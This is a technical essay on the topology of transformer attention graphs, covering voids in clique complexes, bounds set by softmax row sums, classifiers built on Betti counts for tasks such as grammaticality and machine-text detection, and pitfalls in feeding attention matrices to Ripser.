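A void needs at least six tokens because the clique complex fills any smaller shell. Four triangles can form a tetrahedron, but then all four tokens are joined to one another and the clique complex fills the inside. With five tokens, two tetrahedra can be glued together along a triangle, with the six outer triangles as the shell. The three edges of the shared triangle are still in the graph, so the clique complex contains that triangle and both solid tetrahedra. Kahle (2007), in *Topology of random clique complexes*, proves that in general a hole of dimension k needs at least 2k + 2 vertices, which is four for a loop and six for a void.

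The six-token void is the octahedron, the eight-sided die used earlier as a picture of β2. It has 12 of the 15 possible edges, and the three missing pairs are disjoint, so each token is joined to every other token except its opposite. Choosing one token from each opposite pair gives a triangle, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 triangles. Any four tokens include an opposite pair, so there are no tetrahedra. The bare graph has 12 − 6 + 1 = 7 independent loops. Seven of the eight triangles are independent and fill all seven loops, so clique β1 is 7 − 7 = 0 and β2 is 8 − 7 = 1.

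No other graph on six tokens has a void. Each token in such a void needs at least four neighbours, as explained below, and none can have five, because a token joined to all the others would fill every void. Each token is therefore unconnected to exactly one other, so the six tokens form three unconnected pairs. There are 15 ways to choose these pairs, so only 15 of the 32,768 possible graphs on six tokens have a void.

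The running example never passes through one of these 15 graphs. An octahedron has 12 edges, and the example jumps from 9 to 13 at t = 0.05, when four edges of equal weight arrive together. Adding those four edges one at a time wouldn't produce an octahedron either, because the three pairs missing at 12 edges would have to be disjoint, and two of them would be the last edges to arrive, the–down and the–SEP, which share a token.

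In a longer text, a void can have more than six tokens. For example, seven tokens enclose a void if five form a ring and the other two are each joined to every token in the ring but not to each other. Additional tokens can also fill an octahedron, for example when one token is joined to all six corners.

### How widely a token must spread its attention

A void requires at least one token to have several strong links, and the row sums limit the strength of those links. We can find how many links the token needs by adding the tokens in text order. Each new token adds the edges that connect it to earlier tokens and all the cliques that these edges complete.

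When a new token v completes a shell, some of the shell's triangles have v as a corner, and the sides opposite v form one or more closed loops among v's earlier neighbours. If triangles among those neighbours fill these loops, each of those triangles forms a solid tetrahedron with v. Adding the boundaries of these tetrahedra to the shell cancels every triangle that touches v and leaves a shell made only of earlier tokens, so v has not created a new void.

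A new void needs a token whose earlier neighbours contain an unfilled loop. A triangle is always filled, so such a loop has at least four tokens, and the token therefore needs at least four earlier neighbours.

In a causal model, the edges from a token to earlier tokens all come from its own row of the attention matrix. With symmetrization by the maximum, four of the weights in that row must be at least t. Softmax also gives the token itself some weight, so those four sum to less than 1 and t must be below 1/4. Symmetrizing by the average instead halves each of these weights and lowers the limit to 1/8.

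In a bidirectional model, an edge can come from either token's row, so the limit is higher. The argument above works for any order of the tokens. In a void that uses as few tokens as possible, any token can be added last, so every token must have at least four neighbours within the void. Such a void with m tokens therefore has at least 2m edges. These edges all come from its m rows, so at least one row has two weights of t or more, and t must be below 1/2. If the graph uses averages, the pairs within the void have a total weight of less than m/2. At least 2m of those pairs must have weight t or more, so t must be below 1/4.

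| Attention | Symmetrization | A void requires | Earliest possible start on the 1 − w scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | maximum | t < 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Bidirectional | average | t < 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Causal | maximum | t < 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Causal | average | t < 1/8 | 0.875 |

Attention can come as close to these limits as we like. Bidirectional attention approaches its limits when six tokens are arranged in a circle and each gives almost half its attention to each of the next two. Every token is then joined to all the others except the one opposite. The limits also apply to matrices averaged over heads, because their rows still sum to 1. They don't apply directly if a program rescales the weights before choosing a threshold.

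This invented causal matrix comes close to the limit of 1/4:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| **2** | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | – | – | – |
| **3** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| **4** | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | – | – |
| **5** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – |
| **6** | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Just above t = 0.23, tokens 2 to 5 form a ring and token 1 is joined to all of them, so the ring is filled. At t = 0.23, token 6 also joins to all four ring tokens, completing a hollow octahedron whose opposite pairs are 1–6, 2–4 and 3–5. The void lasts until t = 0.05, when the edges 2–4 and 3–5 appear and fill it. Its H2 bar runs from 0.77 to 0.95.

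The limits restrict the threshold more than the number of voids, which can be large, but only if attention is arranged in a particular way. In a causal text of 128 tokens, for example, the first four could form an unfilled ring, and each of the other 124 could give a weight of 0.24 to each of those four. At t = 0.24, the first of the 124 fills the ring, and each later token encloses one more void, for a total of 123. This is the maximum for that length and threshold. The first five tokens can't make any voids, and each later token adds at most one because its row has room for only four such weights.

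### Voids in heads with a sink

If the first token in a causal head is a moderately strong sink, receiving at least a quarter of every later token's attention, then β2 is 0 at every threshold. At thresholds of 1/4 and above, the row sums rule out voids. At lower thresholds, the first token is joined to all the others, and this hub rules out voids.

The argument requires the sink weight to be at least a quarter in every row. The average sink weights mentioned earlier, 46.7 percent across one model and 83 percent in one of its layers, are well above that, but individual rows could still fall below it.

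If exactly one token isn't joined to the sink, the rest of the complex is a cone and has no holes. Adding that token creates as many voids as there are unfilled loops among its neighbours. In the matrix above, token 6 is the only one not joined to the sink, and its four neighbours form one unfilled ring, so there is one void.

This also explains why the gaps described in the previous section create loops rather than voids. In a head that attends to the sink and the previous token, a token that doesn't attend to the sink has at most two neighbours, and two neighbours can't form a ring. In a graph with a single gap, a void can appear only if the token that doesn't attend to the sink is linked to at least four other tokens.

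With several gaps, the token that completes a void may itself attend to the sink, but the threshold t must then be lower. If the token gives the sink a weight of s, then 3t < 1 − s, because the unfilled loop among its earlier neighbours includes at least three tokens besides the sink. For example, t must be below 0.178 if s is 0.467, and below 0.057 if s is 0.83.

### Voids in random graphs

Voids aren't rare in graphs generally. The standard comparison is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which each pair of n vertices is joined independently with probability p. Kahle proved that as n grows, the clique complex almost always has voids if p is a fixed power of n between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3). For n = 128, these bounds give an edge density of about 0.09 to 0.20, or roughly 720 to 1,610 edges.

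The lower exponent comes from counting octahedra. There are on the order of n⁶ ways to choose six vertices, and the 12 edges are all present with probability p¹², so the expected number of octahedra is on the order of (np²)⁶, which starts to grow when p passes n^(−1/2). The upper exponent comes from counting the vertices joined to all three corners of a triangle. Each other vertex is joined to all three with probability p³, so the expected number is about np³. Once p passes n^(−1/3), a typical triangle is part of a tetrahedron, and tetrahedra begin to fill the voids.

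These are rough limits. *Maximal persistence in random clique complexes* (2022) restates the theorem and describes it as having "roughly identified the threshold" at which homology appears. Kahle (2012), in *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of random flag complexes*, gives a more precise upper limit of (2 ln n / n)^(1/3), the density at which all but a few triangles are part of a tetrahedron. For n = 128 this is about 0.42, twice the value from the exponent alone. The corresponding theorem for the lower limit guarantees voids from a density of (3/n)^(1/2), about 0.15.

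All these theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, so they may not closely describe a text of 128 tokens. In a random graph with 128 vertices, the expected number of octahedra is only about 0.02 at a density of 0.09 and about 6 at a density of 0.15.

Kahle (2013), in *Topology of random simplicial complexes*, offers a better estimate for moderate n. In a random clique complex, one Betti number usually dominates at any given density. Its value should therefore be close to the size of the expected Euler characteristic (less one for the single component), which is

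−1 + n − C(n,2)p + C(n,3)p³ − C(n,4)p⁶ + …

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k vertices from n. Kahle compares this estimate with the average of 50 simulated filtrations on 25 vertices and finds a strikingly good fit. For 128 vertices, it gives about 580 voids at a density of 0.20 and about 1,070 at 0.25. The simpler limiting formula, C(n,3)p³, would give about 2,730 at 0.20, nearly five times as many.

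Attention graphs can't reach these densities at high thresholds. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, a graph on 128 tokens has at most 1,152 edges at t = 0.1, a density of 0.14. A random graph of that density has only three or four octahedra on average. A density of 0.20 means more than 12 edges per token, so at least one row must have 13 weights of t or more. This requires t < 1/13, or about 0.077. So even if attention placed its edges at random, large numbers of voids would appear only at low thresholds.

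### Random and geometric matrices

Edges in real networks usually aren't placed at random. Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, compared two kinds of symmetric 88 × 88 matrix. One kind had independent random entries. The other was built from random points in a cube of between 5 and 88 dimensions, with larger entries for closer pairs of points. For each matrix, they added edges from the largest entry to the smallest and plotted β1, β2 and β3 of the clique complex against edge density, which gives one "Betti curve" for each Betti number.

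All the curves for random matrices rose to a single peak and then fell. The peaks increased with dimension, so there were more voids at the peak of β2 than loops at the peak of β1. The peaks for geometric matrices were much lower and decreased with dimension. The triangle inequality explains this difference because it makes cliques form early and fill holes soon after they open, which also shortens the life of loops in spatial networks.

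*Clique topology of real symmetric matrices* (2015) summarises each curve by the area under it, called the total Betti number, and proposes using this number to test whether a matrix is random or geometric. Giusti and colleagues applied such a test to the correlations between 88 place cells in a rat's hippocampus, which are neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The curves were about a tenth as high as those of the same matrix with its entries shuffled, and they matched the curves of geometric matrices.

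Two of their controls are relevant to attention. In one, they drew random matrices whose expected row sums matched those of the data. These matrices still gave curves like those of fully random matrices, so unequal totals among the neurons couldn't explain the low counts. Similarly, uneven attention across tokens need not by itself produce few voids, though a token dominant enough to become a hub is a different case.

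The other control scrambled the locations each simulated neuron responded to. This destroyed the geometry, but β1 stayed within the geometric range, and only β2 and β3 showed the change. Voids can therefore carry information that loops don't, so β2 is worth computing even where one expects it to be small.

Betti curves plotted against edge density depend only on the order of the entries, so they don't show how far apart the thresholds are. When attention is very diffuse, the thresholds can be very close together. Suppose a bidirectional head spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens, except for tiny random differences. The pairs then pass the threshold in nearly random order. As t falls through a narrow range around 1/128, the graph passes through every density, and the number of voids should peak at about a thousand. Their bars would be extremely short, and a study that uses a few fixed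 thresholds would almost certainly miss them.

A causal head with nearly even attention has no voids at any threshold if the random differences between its weights are small enough. Token i attends to each visible token with weight about 1/i, so all of its edges to earlier tokens appear before any edge from token i + 1. Each new token then attaches to earlier tokens that are already joined to one another, so its neighbours can't contain an unfilled loop.

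### Reported H2 findings

Many papers on attention don't report voids because their methods don't measure them. Kushnareva and colleagues compute barcodes only for H0 and H1, as do Cherniavskii and colleagues. AlMarri studies only components, and Samaga and colleagues use the bare graph. None of this is evidence that β2 is zero. In their review, Sekuloski and colleagues list the limited use of higher-dimensional homology among the field's open mathematical challenges.

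The computation H2 requires is one likely reason to stop at H1. H2 involves tetrahedra, and 128 tokens have 10,668,000 possible ones, about 31 times the number of possible triangles. Across BERT's 144 heads, that makes about 1.5 billion per text. A program like Ripser avoids much of this work, but computing H2 still takes considerably more work than counting components.

*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) states in its abstract that adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) alter "H1 loops and H2 voids" in attention maps. The team ran Ripser for H0, H1 and H2, according to the appendix, but the persistence diagrams and Betti curves in the paper are all for H1, and the table of links with linguistic features covers H0. The paper gives no β2 counts, so a reader can't tell how many voids there were or how they changed.

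Tsai and colleagues also suggest that voids may indicate "constraints or information bottlenecks". That interpretation comes from point clouds, where a void is a region of space that contains no data points. In an attention graph, the smallest void consists of three pairs of tokens, in which each token is strongly linked to all the others except its partner. To find out whether this arrangement restricts the flow of information, one would have to trace what the tokens pass to one another.

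The claim that voids are rare in attention therefore rests mainly on the derivation, because few published counts are available to test it. The derivation is strongest for causal heads with a sink that reaches every token, where β2 must be 0 once the sink's share is at least a quarter. It is much weaker for bidirectional heads at low thresholds, where the row sums allow dense graphs and diffuse attention could produce many short-lived voids.

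A simple test can often show that a graph has no voids without computing any homology. The test removes every token that has fewer than four neighbours, then repeats on the remaining tokens, since each removal can leave others with too few. Any void that uses as few tokens as possible survives, because each of its tokens has at least four neighbours within the void. If fewer than six tokens remain, there are too few for a void, so β2 is 0. In the running example at t = 0.05, the test removes "the", which has only three neighbours, and leaves five tokens, so β2 is 0.

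## What classifiers built on these counts show

Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya used only β0 and β1 of the bare graph as a classifier's input. Their work, submitted to a workshop in 2020, is still the most direct test of whether the two counts are useful, because later studies combined them with many other features.

They started with copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of one task. The three tasks were judging whether sentences from CoLA (the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of English examples from linguistics publications) are grammatical, telling positive from negative film reviews on IMDB, and spotting spam among text messages. For each text, they computed both counts at six thresholds in all 144 heads. They then trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results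 and turns the sum into a probability.

The main measure was the Matthews score, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. It suits CoLA because about 70 percent of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answers "acceptable" is right about 70 percent of the time but has a score of 0.

| | CoLA development | CoLA test | IMDB | SMS spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.559 | 0.492 | 0.833 | 0.941 |
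| β0 and β1, all 144 heads | 0.549 | 0.508 | 0.812 | 0.950 |
| β0 and β1, best 12 heads | 0.532 | 0.463 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| β0 and β1, best 3 heads | 0.452 | 0.456 | 0.799 | 0.809 |
| β0 and β1, best head | 0.427 | 0.385 | 0.735 | 0.606 |
| Number of test texts | 1,043 | 1,033 | 1,415 | 556 |

With all heads, classifiers built on the counts score slightly higher than BERT in two comparisons and slightly lower in two. The lead on spam is one message, since 98.9 and 98.7 percent of 556 are 550 and 549. The lead of 0.016 on the CoLA test set is also too small to mean much with about a thousand sentences. The paper's description of the results as "on par" is fair.

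The scores in the bottom row are more surprising because each classifier uses only 12 numbers from one head. On IMDB, such a classifier labels 86.9 percent of reviews correctly, compared with 91.7 percent for BERT. On spam, the classifier using the best head scores 92.3 percent, which is less impressive because about 86 percent of the messages are legitimate.

All these counts come from a BERT model already fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuning changes the attention weights, so the counts may simply reflect the model's own classification. The experiment shows that the counts contain information about that classification, but not that one could read grammar or sentiment from the attention graphs of an untrained or general-purpose model.

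### A classifier on edges and components

Suppose the logistic regression gives β0 the weight a and β1 the weight b for some head and threshold. Substituting β1 = E − V + β0 gives

aβ0 + bβ1 = (a + b)β0 + bE − bV

The classifier is therefore a weighted sum of component counts (β0), edge counts and the length of the text. The edge counts don't depend on which tokens the edges join, so only β0 can give the classifier information about how the edges are arranged.

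Later work gives some evidence on which of these matters most. Cherniavskii and colleagues estimated how much each of their principal components mattered for CoLA using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. The leading component, with an importance of 3.179, consists mainly of the number of edges, the average number of edges per token and the number of connected components, all from heads in BERT's last layer. A component made of cycle counts from the same heads came second, at 0.601. A classifier using only the leading component had a Matthews score of 0.609 on sentences from the same publications as the training data, compared with 0.632 for all 100 components. The gap was wider on sentences from other publications, at 0.482 against 0.558.

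This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish whether β1 adds anything. It is unclear from the description of the second component whether its "cycles" are β1 or simple directed cycles, which are also in the feature set. Simple directed cycles seem more likely, because β1 usually rises and falls with the number of edges and should end up in the same component as the edge count.

Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, examined which heads their classifier relied on. For CoLA, the three most influential heads sent nearly all their attention to SEP. The graph of such a head is close to a star, so each component bar is 1 minus the weight between one token and SEP. One could read the same numbers from a single column of the attention matrix. Using only two heads, the classifier reached 82.1 percent accuracy, slightly more than BERT itself, so a good part of the topological difference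 between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences may be how strongly each token attends to SEP.

### Detecting machine-written text

In 2021, Kushnareva and colleagues tested three groups of features on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written texts, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The groups were counts at fixed thresholds, barcode features, and distances to simple patterns such as "attend to the previous token".

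| Accuracy in percent | WebText and GPT-2 Small | Amazon reviews and GPT-2 XL | RealNews and GROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| All three groups | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| Threshold features | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Distances to patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| Barcode features | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |

The threshold features also include the three counts from the directed graph, so the 86.9 percent doesn't come from β0 and β1 alone. The distances to patterns involve no components or loops, yet they perform almost as well. On the other two datasets, the features match BERT, but both perform poorly.

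The sum of the H0 bars is the most effective single feature, scoring 82 percent on WebText, though the paper doesn't make clear whether that score uses the sum from one head or the sums from all 144. Differences in text length are unlikely to be the main reason for this result. Short texts tend to have lower sums and were probably more common among the machine-written texts, whose lengths varied more, but the human texts had the lower sums.

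Kushnareva and colleagues report a minor loss from dropping the H1 barcodes and the counts of directed cycles, but they give no figures for it. They kept β1 of the bare graph, so the loss doesn't measure β1's contribution.

They also trained two classifiers for each head, one on the head's output and one on its topological features, to predict properties of a sentence such as its length or the depth of its syntax tree. The topological features retained information about surface properties and syntax, but did much worse than the head's output on most of the tasks about meaning. Success on length was guaranteed because one of the features is the number of bars, so the result for syntax is more informative. The barcode features predicted tree depth best in layers 5 to 9, while the outputs did so in layers 1 to 5.

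Kushnareva and colleagues also trained the classifiers on text from the smallest GPT-2 model and tested them on text from larger ones. The classifiers that used threshold features lost less accuracy than the other methods, although fine-tuned BERT was slightly better on the small model's text. All these generators are several years old, so the results may not carry over to text from current models.

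### Judging grammar

Cherniavskii and colleagues applied the same groups of features to acceptability in English, Italian and Swedish. For English they used CoLA's two development sets: an in-domain set, with sentences from the same publications as the training data, and an out-of-domain set, with sentences from other publications.

A classifier using all features from a fine-tuned BERT raised the Matthews score from BERT's 0.580 to 0.725 in domain, but only from 0.536 to 0.565 out of domain. Most of the gain therefore seems tied to the kinds of sentence in the training sources. The average H0 bar length alone gave 0.635 in domain and 0.542 out of domain. In Italian, using all features raised the score from 0.351 to 0.597 on the development set, but only from 0.382 to 0.424 on the test set. In Swedish, they scored slightly below BERT on both sets.

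Without fine-tuning, the English scores fell to 0.420 on both sets for all features, and to 0.338 and 0.372 for the average bar length. This supports the suspicion that the counts partly reflect what BERT learned from the labels. But the scores are still well above zero, so BERT's attention contains some information about grammar even without fine-tuning.

The best evidence for this comes from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. From each pair, Cherniavskii and colleagues chose as acceptable the sentence with the shorter average H0 bar. With one head of BERT, without fine-tuning, this method was right for 75.4 percent of pairs. A vote among selected heads of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, reached 87.8 percent, close to the 88.6 percent for people. Most pairs have the same number of tokens, so length can't explain these results.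 But the method needs labelled pairs to select the heads, since a vote among all 144 RoBERTa heads was right for only 74.3 percent of pairs.

### Simpler attention statistics

None of these studies compared the component barcode with statistics that take equally little compute and come directly from the attention matrix, without a graph. AlMarri made that comparison in November 2026, again on CoLA. The topological classifier used ten summaries of the H0 bars from each of BERT's 144 heads, for a total of 1,440 features. The alternative used four averages per head: the entropy of a row, the largest weight in a row, the weight a token gives itself, and the difference between the two directions of attention. Both classifiers used logistic regression with the same settings.

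AlMarri first removed duplicate sentences, sentences with conflicting labels, and test sentences that appeared in BERT's fine-tuning data. The table gives Matthews scores with 95 percent intervals from resampling the test sentences 2,000 times.

| | In domain (521 sentences) | Out of domain (497 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| H0 summaries | 0.585 (0.508 to 0.661) | 0.438 (0.352 to 0.519) |
| Four attention statistics | 0.639 (0.562 to 0.708) | 0.508 (0.425 to 0.583) |
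| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.599 (0.525 to 0.674) | 0.545 (0.464 to 0.623) |
| Sentence length only | 0 | 0 |

The H0 summaries score lowest of the three real classifiers on both sets. Because all the classifiers were tested on the same sentences, the interval for the difference between two of them is more informative than their separate intervals. Out of domain, H0 is clearly behind BERT, by 0.107 (0.041 to 0.174). It is behind the four statistics by 0.070, but that interval includes zero (−0.001 to 0.140). In domain, neither difference is clear.

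A stricter selection that removes two more out-of-domain sentences moves the second interval just below zero (−0.148 to −0.002). Because this result depends on two sentences, it is safer to say that H0 showed no advantage over the simple statistics than that it is worse.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. The 497 out-of-domain sentences come from only six publications, one of which supplies 210. When AlMarri resampled whole publications instead of sentences, the interval for BERT's own score widened from 0.464–0.623 to 0.290–0.673. The H0 classifier has no such interval, because the record of the experiment no longer contains its individual predictions. For the same reason, nobody can recalculate the scores of the two attention-based classifiers from that record.

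The experiment used one English dataset and one BERT model, fine-tuned for one epoch. It didn't test directed features or H0 combined with the simple statistics. It also didn't test H1, so it can't show whether counting loops would have closed the gap.

The out-of-domain result also differs from that of Cherniavskii and colleagues, where the average H0 bar length alone scored about the same as BERT (0.542 against 0.536). Two differences could plausibly explain this. Cherniavskii and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for four epochs instead of one, and their H0 classifier had 144 features instead of 1,440, which makes overfitting less likely. They also symmetrized by taking the maximum of the two weights, while AlMarri averages them, but this is probably not the reason. Perez and Reinauer tried both methods on CoLA and found Matthews scores within 0.01 of each other.

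### Filling in the triangles

Perez and Reinauer come closest to testing whether the clique complex improves on the bare graph. They computed barcodes from the same fine-tuned BERT heads twice, once with edges only and once with triangles filled in, converted the barcodes into small images, and trained an image classifier on them. The Matthews scores for CoLA, with symmetrization by the maximum, were:

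| Passes of fine-tuning | BERT | Edges only | Triangles filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| 20 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

Filling the triangles raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, no more than the variation between repeated runs (about 0.3). The triangles made no consistent difference on the film reviews, and the filled version did worse at every stage of fine-tuning with a classifier designed for that dataset. The filled version also took 20 times as long as BERT to process a text, while the edges-only version took twice as long. When Perez and Reinauer kept only the 30 most useful heads, the edges-only version did slightly better than the filled one (82.4 against 82.0 percent). They recommend removing heads rather than adding triangles.

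This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clique β1, because the filled version also adds H2 features. The description mentions filled triangles but no solid tetrahedra. If tetrahedra were left out, any four mutually joined tokens form a hollow shell that never fills, so the H2 features mostly count such groups rather than true voids. Leaving them out doesn't affect H1.

### The case for the counts

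β0 and β1 have the advantage of being simple and few. On IMDB, a classifier using 12 numbers that encode no words or token positions came within five percentage points of BERT. The counts also take little compute. Cherniavskii and colleagues needed at most two hours to compute all their features for an entire acceptability dataset, with 24 percent of that time spent on the threshold features and 70 percent on the barcodes. Because the counts have the same format for every text, they also allow comparisons between attention matrices of different sizes.

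Two of these advantages have limits. The counts save space and may help with interpretation, but computing them still requires running BERT. The best results also require fine-tuning BERT, after which it can do the classification itself. The counts ignore the positions of the tokens in a given matrix, but as AlMarri points out, reordering the sentence can change the matrix, so the counts can still depend on word order.

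Perez and Reinauer also claim that their topological classifier is robust. They altered film reviews until BERT misclassified them, and the topological classifier kept its answer for 46 of the 89 altered reviews. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacks were tailored to BERT. A fair comparison would also tailor attacks to the topological classifier.

### The missing test

To test whether loops contribute anything, one would replace β1 and keep the heads, thresholds, symmetrization, texts and type of classifier the same. All texts should have the same length, or every version should include V as a feature. Four replacements are worth making.

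| Features | Purpose |
|---|---|
| β0 and E | Check that β1 acts only as an edge count |
| E alone | Find out whether the arrangement of edges matters at all |
| β0 and clique β1 | Find out whether open loops can stand in for the edge count |
| β0, E and clique β1 | Find out whether open loops add to edges and components |

The result of the first comparison is largely predictable, because at a fixed length any weighted sum of β0 and β1 is also a weighted sum of β0 and E, plus a constant. A logistic regression can differ between the two pairs only because the usual penalty on large weights affects them differently. A large change in the score would suggest a counting error, such as including self-attention in E.

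The last row is the main test, with "β0 and E" as its baseline. Clique β1 is 0 for every text in heads where SEP is joined to every other token, so any benefit from adding it would have to come from the other heads.

CoLA is too small to detect a difference of 0.02 between two classifiers. AlMarri's interval for the difference between the H0 summaries and the simple statistics was 0.14 wide with 497 sentences. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 6,000 sentences, or fewer if the two classifiers agree more often than AlMarri's did. The WebText collection is a better choice because it has 5,000 test texts, most of them long enough to fill all 128 places.

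No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this comparison. Bazarova and colleagues use only components, while Voronkova and colleagues use both components and loops to detect faulty program code. For one model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Voronkova and colleagues' classifier scored 86.4 on a scale where guessing gives 50. Prompt length scored 58.0, and the eigenvalues of the attention matrix scored 75.1. In a causal model these eigenvalues are the weights that tokens give themselves, so these weights alone are enough to score 75.1. The classifier also receives the average of these weights for each head, so its lead over the eigenvalues doesn't measure what the loops contribute.

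## How to check a reported Betti number

Most of these checks need only arithmetic and numbers that a paper usually reports. The order matters because the later answers mean little without the earlier ones.

1. What are the vertices? They are usually tokens, but some papers use heads, reasoning steps or internal states.
2. How did the researchers symmetrize the matrix? The choice changes the graph, and some software ignores half of an unsymmetrized matrix.
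3. Is the figure a count at one threshold or a number of bars? For components, the number of bars is just the number of vertices.
4. Does the complex include filled triangles? If the barcode comes from Ripser, it does. If the paper takes the homology of graphs, it doesn't.
5. Up to which dimension did the program run? If it never computed β2, the result isn't a β2 of 0.
6. What do E, V and β0 predict? On a bare graph they fix β1 exactly, and in a clique complex E − V + β0 is an upper limit.
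7. What does a random graph of the same size give? Without that number, nobody can call a loop count high or low.

Even in a careful paper, it is easy to confuse the Betti number at a given threshold with the total number of bars. Snopov and Golubinsky state their symmetrization clearly, but one of their features is the total number of points on the persistence diagram, which has one point per bar. In dimension 0, that total is the number of tokens in the code sample (or one less, if the infinite bar is left out).

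A paper can avoid symmetrizing by using the method in Turner (2019), *Rips filtrations for quasimetric spaces and asymmetric functions with stability results*, which extends the usual construction to inputs where the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. The paper has to say if it does this, since ordinary software assumes one distance per pair.

### Vertices that are not tokens

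Suppose someone writes each of BERT's 144 attention matrices for a sentence as a list of numbers and treats each list as a point in space. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each point has 400 coordinates. The distance between two points measures how much the two heads differ. A loop in H1 is then a ring of heads, each similar to its neighbours on the ring but not to the heads across from it. Such a loop can appear even if all 144 attention graphs are stars, which have no loops. The limits that softmax places on attention graphs don't apply to it either, because the distances from one head to the others don't have to add up to a fixed total.

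The number of component bars indicates what the vertices are. If it is 144 for every text, the vertices are heads, and if it grows with the text, they are probably tokens.

### What Ripser reads

The Python version of Ripser, by Tralie and Saul (2018), accepts a square matrix of distances. When the matrix is dense and has zeros on its diagonal, the program keeps only the entries above the diagonal. This is harmless if the matrix is symmetric, but an unsymmetrized causal attention matrix has only masked zeros above the diagonal. Subtracting the weights from 1 turns those zeros into ones, so the program places every pair of tokens at distance 1, whatever the text.

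The diagonal of 1 − A causes a separate problem. The distance from a token to itself should be 0, but each diagonal entry is 1 minus the token's self-attention. If any of these entries isn't zero, the program converts the matrix to a sparse format and treats the diagonal entries as the levels at which the vertices appear. An edge can then have a lower level than one of its endpoints. The documentation for giotto-ai's *gph.ripser_parallel*, a function in a related package, warns that an edge's value should be no smaller than those of its two vertices.

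A four-token causal matrix shows the damage. Tokens 3 and 4 both attend to tokens 1 and 2, which makes a square.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| **2** | 0.05 | 0.95 | – | – |
| **3** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | – |
| **4** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

| Input | Lengths of the finite component bars | Loop bars |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two directions, diagonal set to 0 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | one, from 0.55 to 0.95 |
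| 1 − A, diagonal set to 0 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1 − A, diagonal unchanged | 0.95, 0.10, 0.05 | none |

The last row assumes that the sparse routine also takes the upper entry of each pair, as giotto-ai documents for its own package. Each token then appears at 1 minus its self-attention weight and merges at 1, so the length of its bar is that weight. All three inputs give four component bars, so counting bars won't detect the mistake.

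There are other traps:

- The program treats a square matrix as a distance matrix only if the user sets an option. Otherwise it prints a warning and uses each row as the coordinates of a point, so two tokens are close if they attend to similar tokens, whether or not they attend to each other.
- A weight that rounds to exactly 1 becomes a distance of 0, which the conversion to sparse format drops. According to the tutorial scikit-tda's *Sparse Distance Matrices*, missing entries count as infinitely far apart, so the strongest possible link can vanish.
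- By default the program stops at H1.

Formats also differ between programs. The original C++ Ripser can read a lower-triangular matrix, which in a causal model holds all the weights.

The remedy is to symmetrize the attention matrix, subtract each entry from 1, and set the diagonal to 0, in that order. A quick test is to run the program on the matrix and on its transpose, because the two barcodes must match. Another is to add up the lengths of the finite component bars, which should total n − 1 minus the weight of the maximum spanning tree.

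### A random baseline for loops

For the number of H1 bars there is an exact baseline. Give each pair of n vertices an independent random distance between 0 and 1, and add the edges from shortest to longest. When an edge arrives at distance p, any other vertex is already joined to both its ends with probability p². The edge therefore has no common neighbour with probability (1 − p²)^(n−2). Exactly n − 1 edges merge two components, and these never have a common neighbour. Every other edge without one opens a loop, so

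expected number of H1 bars = (n(n − 1)/2) × ∫₀¹ (1 − p²)^(n−2) dp − (n − 1)

For four vertices, the formula gives 6 × 8/15 − 3 = 0.2, which is correct because a loop appears only if the first four edges form a square, and 3 of the 15 possible sets of four edges do. The formula gives about 33 bars for 26 vertices and about 513 for 128.

These bars don't all exist at once. For 26 vertices, the largest β1 at any one threshold is about 20, according to the Euler-characteristic estimate used earlier for voids. So a reader needs to know whether a paper reports the total number of bars or β1 at a single threshold before choosing the baseline.

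A random distance matrix does not preserve the row sums or the causal mask. A closer control shuffles the weights within each row, only among the tokens that row's token can attend to. This preserves how widely each token spreads its attention and changes only where the attention goes. The shuffle removes any attention sink, so a study of sinks should add a version that keeps the first column fixed and shuffles the rest.

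### The Betti numbers of Ruscio and colleagues

Ruscio and colleagues ran Ripser on 1 minus the attention matrix for 500 sentences of 6 to 50 tokens, taken from Wikipedia articles on science, medicine and mathematics. They report averages for early and late layers. "Persistence" here refers to the component bars.

| Model | β0, early → late | β1, early → late | Persistence, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
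| Pythia-2.8B | 25.72 → 25.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.1825 → 0.0760 |
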